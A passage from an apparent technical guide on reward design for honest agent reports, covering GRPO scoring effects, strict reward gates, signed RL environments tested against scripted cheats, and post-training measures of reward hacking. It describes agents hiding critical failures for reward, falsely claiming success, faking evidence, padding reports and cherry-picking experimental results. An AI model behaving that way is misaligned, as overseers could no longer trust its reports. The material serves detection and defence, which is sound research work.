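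Filler is also rewarded again. Padded scores only 0.0008 more than False success, but in a group with three False success reports it too gets an advantage of +1.73, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, Padded's advantage is 0.0006, while Silent's in the previous example is still 0.085. To guard against a related problem, Yu and colleagues rescale scores within a group using a formula that does not raise the group to full credit when every answer fails an essential criterion.

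Finally, the agent loses less reward for hiding one critical failure. A report that leaves out only the unconverted file scores 0.417, a loss of 0.583 instead of the whole reward. If a task grader gives more than 0.583 for the appearance of success, hiding the file raises the agent's total reward.

*H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) compared strict and softer gates on mathematics problems, using a reward that combined a correct answer with a judge's score for the reasoning. With the strict gate, which gave wrong answers no reward, the model solved 45.7% of the test problems, compared with 41.3% with a softer gate and 39.1% with no gate. The judge gave a high reasoning score to 18.7% of wrong answers under the softer gate and 34.2% without a gate. However, the researchers used 105 of their 151 problems for training, which left 46 for testing, so the strict gate's lead in accuracy amounts to only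 two or three problems.

A reasonable plan is to begin with the graded version and switch to the strict gate once most groups contain a full report. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a useful number to watch, the share of prompts for which the attempts receive different rewards. This share should be calculated with the strict gate even while training uses the graded version. When a gate almost never opens, *What Broke & Why* suggests instead training on good examples first or beginning with easier tasks. For reports, the examples could be full accounts of failed episodes.

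### Signed RL environments

The signed RL environments that Ghosh released in November 2026 already test their rewards in a similar way. A process outside the agent's reach signs a record of each command and network request before it takes effect. It also signs a record of any access to files that the task puts off limits. After the episode, a verifier without network access calculates the reward from these records and the final state of the task's files and services. The verifier does not use the agent's transcript, and anyone with the records can recalculate the reward.

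Before releasing a task, Ghosh runs honest solutions and scripted cheats through the same system as a real agent. Every honest solution must score 1 and every cheat must score 0. Each task has two honest solutions that use different methods, to check that the grader doesn't reward only one. The release contains 40 different cheats, including false reports, faked evidence and reports that avoid committing to a result. Most of them do all the honest work and add a single fault, so the grader must give them a 0 for that fault alone.

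The earlier library task, prove-your-work, applies this to reporting. One visible test fails for every correct solution, so an agent with correct code should report "failed". It still earns the full reward if its code passes the hidden tests, it has not altered the visible tests or their data, and the reported result matches its last full test run on the final code. An agent that reports a result without running the tests scores 0, even if its code is correct. In the release test, 22 scripted cheats scored 0 on this task.

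Some of the first versions of the graders accepted a cheat, and others gave honest work a zero. Ghosh fixed each error, added a test for it and issued a new version, though one known loophole remains. Ghosh tested models on the tasks but did not train any on these rewards, and warns that a model trained against the graders may find loopholes that don't show up in ordinary episodes.

On the six sample reports, the combined rule meets the same standard because Full scores 1 and the rest score 0. The graded version can't meet it because Silent earns 0.125, so a developer would have to test how it ranks the reports instead. Both rules are harder to test than Ghosh's graders. Ghosh's verifier must return identical verdicts when it scores the same record twice, but a language model that splits and checks claims may return different ones. A developer should therefore score each test report many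 times and record how often the ranking is wrong.

### What to measure after training

A rising reward can mean that reports have improved or that the agent has learned to exploit the checker's mistakes. To tell which, the developer needs a checker that was not used in training.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared a training checker with a panel of three stronger models. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the trained model had just begun to earn credit and measured the share for which all three panel models would not give credit. With a weak training checker, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The training reward kept rising until the end of training or close to it, while the panel's score peaked earlier. With a stronger checker, the share stayed between 15% and 28%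 and did not climb.

The second checker should also use different criteria from the first. Even after training with the stronger checker, judges that used the checklist preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less correct and less concise.

Absolute rates of overclaiming depend heavily on the judge. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on scientists' real requests, at least one of three judges flagged overclaiming in 54.4% of runs, but all three flagged it in only 12.9%. A developer should therefore use the same judges before and after training, and have people label a sample of claims. According to *Beyond fabrication* (October 2026), no known study had checked such verdicts claim by claim against blinded human labels.

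| Measure | What to calculate | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Claims by verdict | Average S, C and U per report | Terse or vague reports |
| Filler share | Irrelevant claims as a share of supported claims | Padding |
| Omission rate | Share of reportable items left out, with critical items separate | Silence about failures |
| False admissions | Reported failures that the record contradicts | Inventing failures to seem honest |
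| Task success | Share of tasks completed, judged without the report | Giving up or avoiding difficult work |
| Spread | Range of every measure across repeated training runs | Results that depend on chance |

**Claims by verdict** show why precision changed. If False success becomes fully supported, the agent may have corrected its false claim, giving counts of (10, 0, 0), or deleted it, giving (9, 0, 0). Completion claims should be counted separately because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a report can misdescribe observations or technical explanations even when the task succeeded. *Beyond fabrication* also separates invented numbers from real ones that an agent attributes to the wrong experiment, because the two errors have different causes and remedies.

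Measuring the filler share requires a separate label for relevance, because filler counts as supported. A developer can also score the trained model's reports with rules that weren't used to train it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* scored five methods' answers with every method's reward. Only two rewards ranked their own model's answers first, and one of those did so only because the other models' answers failed its format check.

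**The omission rate** should cover only episodes that had something to report. Otherwise, an agent that fails less often would appear more candid. In the delegation experiment by Smyth and colleagues, agents covered more files and made fewer false claims of full coverage overall, yet they overclaimed in 50.3% of the reviews that remained incomplete. The items to report should include choices as well as errors. *Beyond fabrication* describes a case study in which research agents ran many nearly identical experiments, submitted the best result and barely mentioned the selection, if at all.

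Test results also depend on the prompts. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, the original three models falsely claimed success after a tool failure in 85.0% of cases when the prompt forced them to choose an answer, but almost never under neutral prompts. A test set of mostly neutral prompts would miss these false claims.

**False admissions** appear to be rare without special training. *AgentSWE* (2026), which asks coding agents to build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the record. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the record, and all nine unsupported reports claimed completion. With only 21 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 13%. If false admissions become common after training, a reward for disclosure or a heavy penalty for omissions is a likely cause.

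Task success has to be measured separately from honesty, or an agent that stops early and admits it will look like an improvement. If a developer saw only the total reward, an honest model could also look no better than one that cheated, as would happen with the small model in Ghosh's task whose honest reports received no reward.

**Spread across runs** matters because admission rates in the experiments by Feng and colleagues varied widely with the random seed alone. Repeated runs can also reveal changes that don't show up in the training reward. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated training that rewarded only the decision, one run ended 0.094 below the model trained on the exact score, although its own reward had stayed near the maximum. Most of its steps had given no training signal, and a strict gate that rarely opens could allow similar drift.
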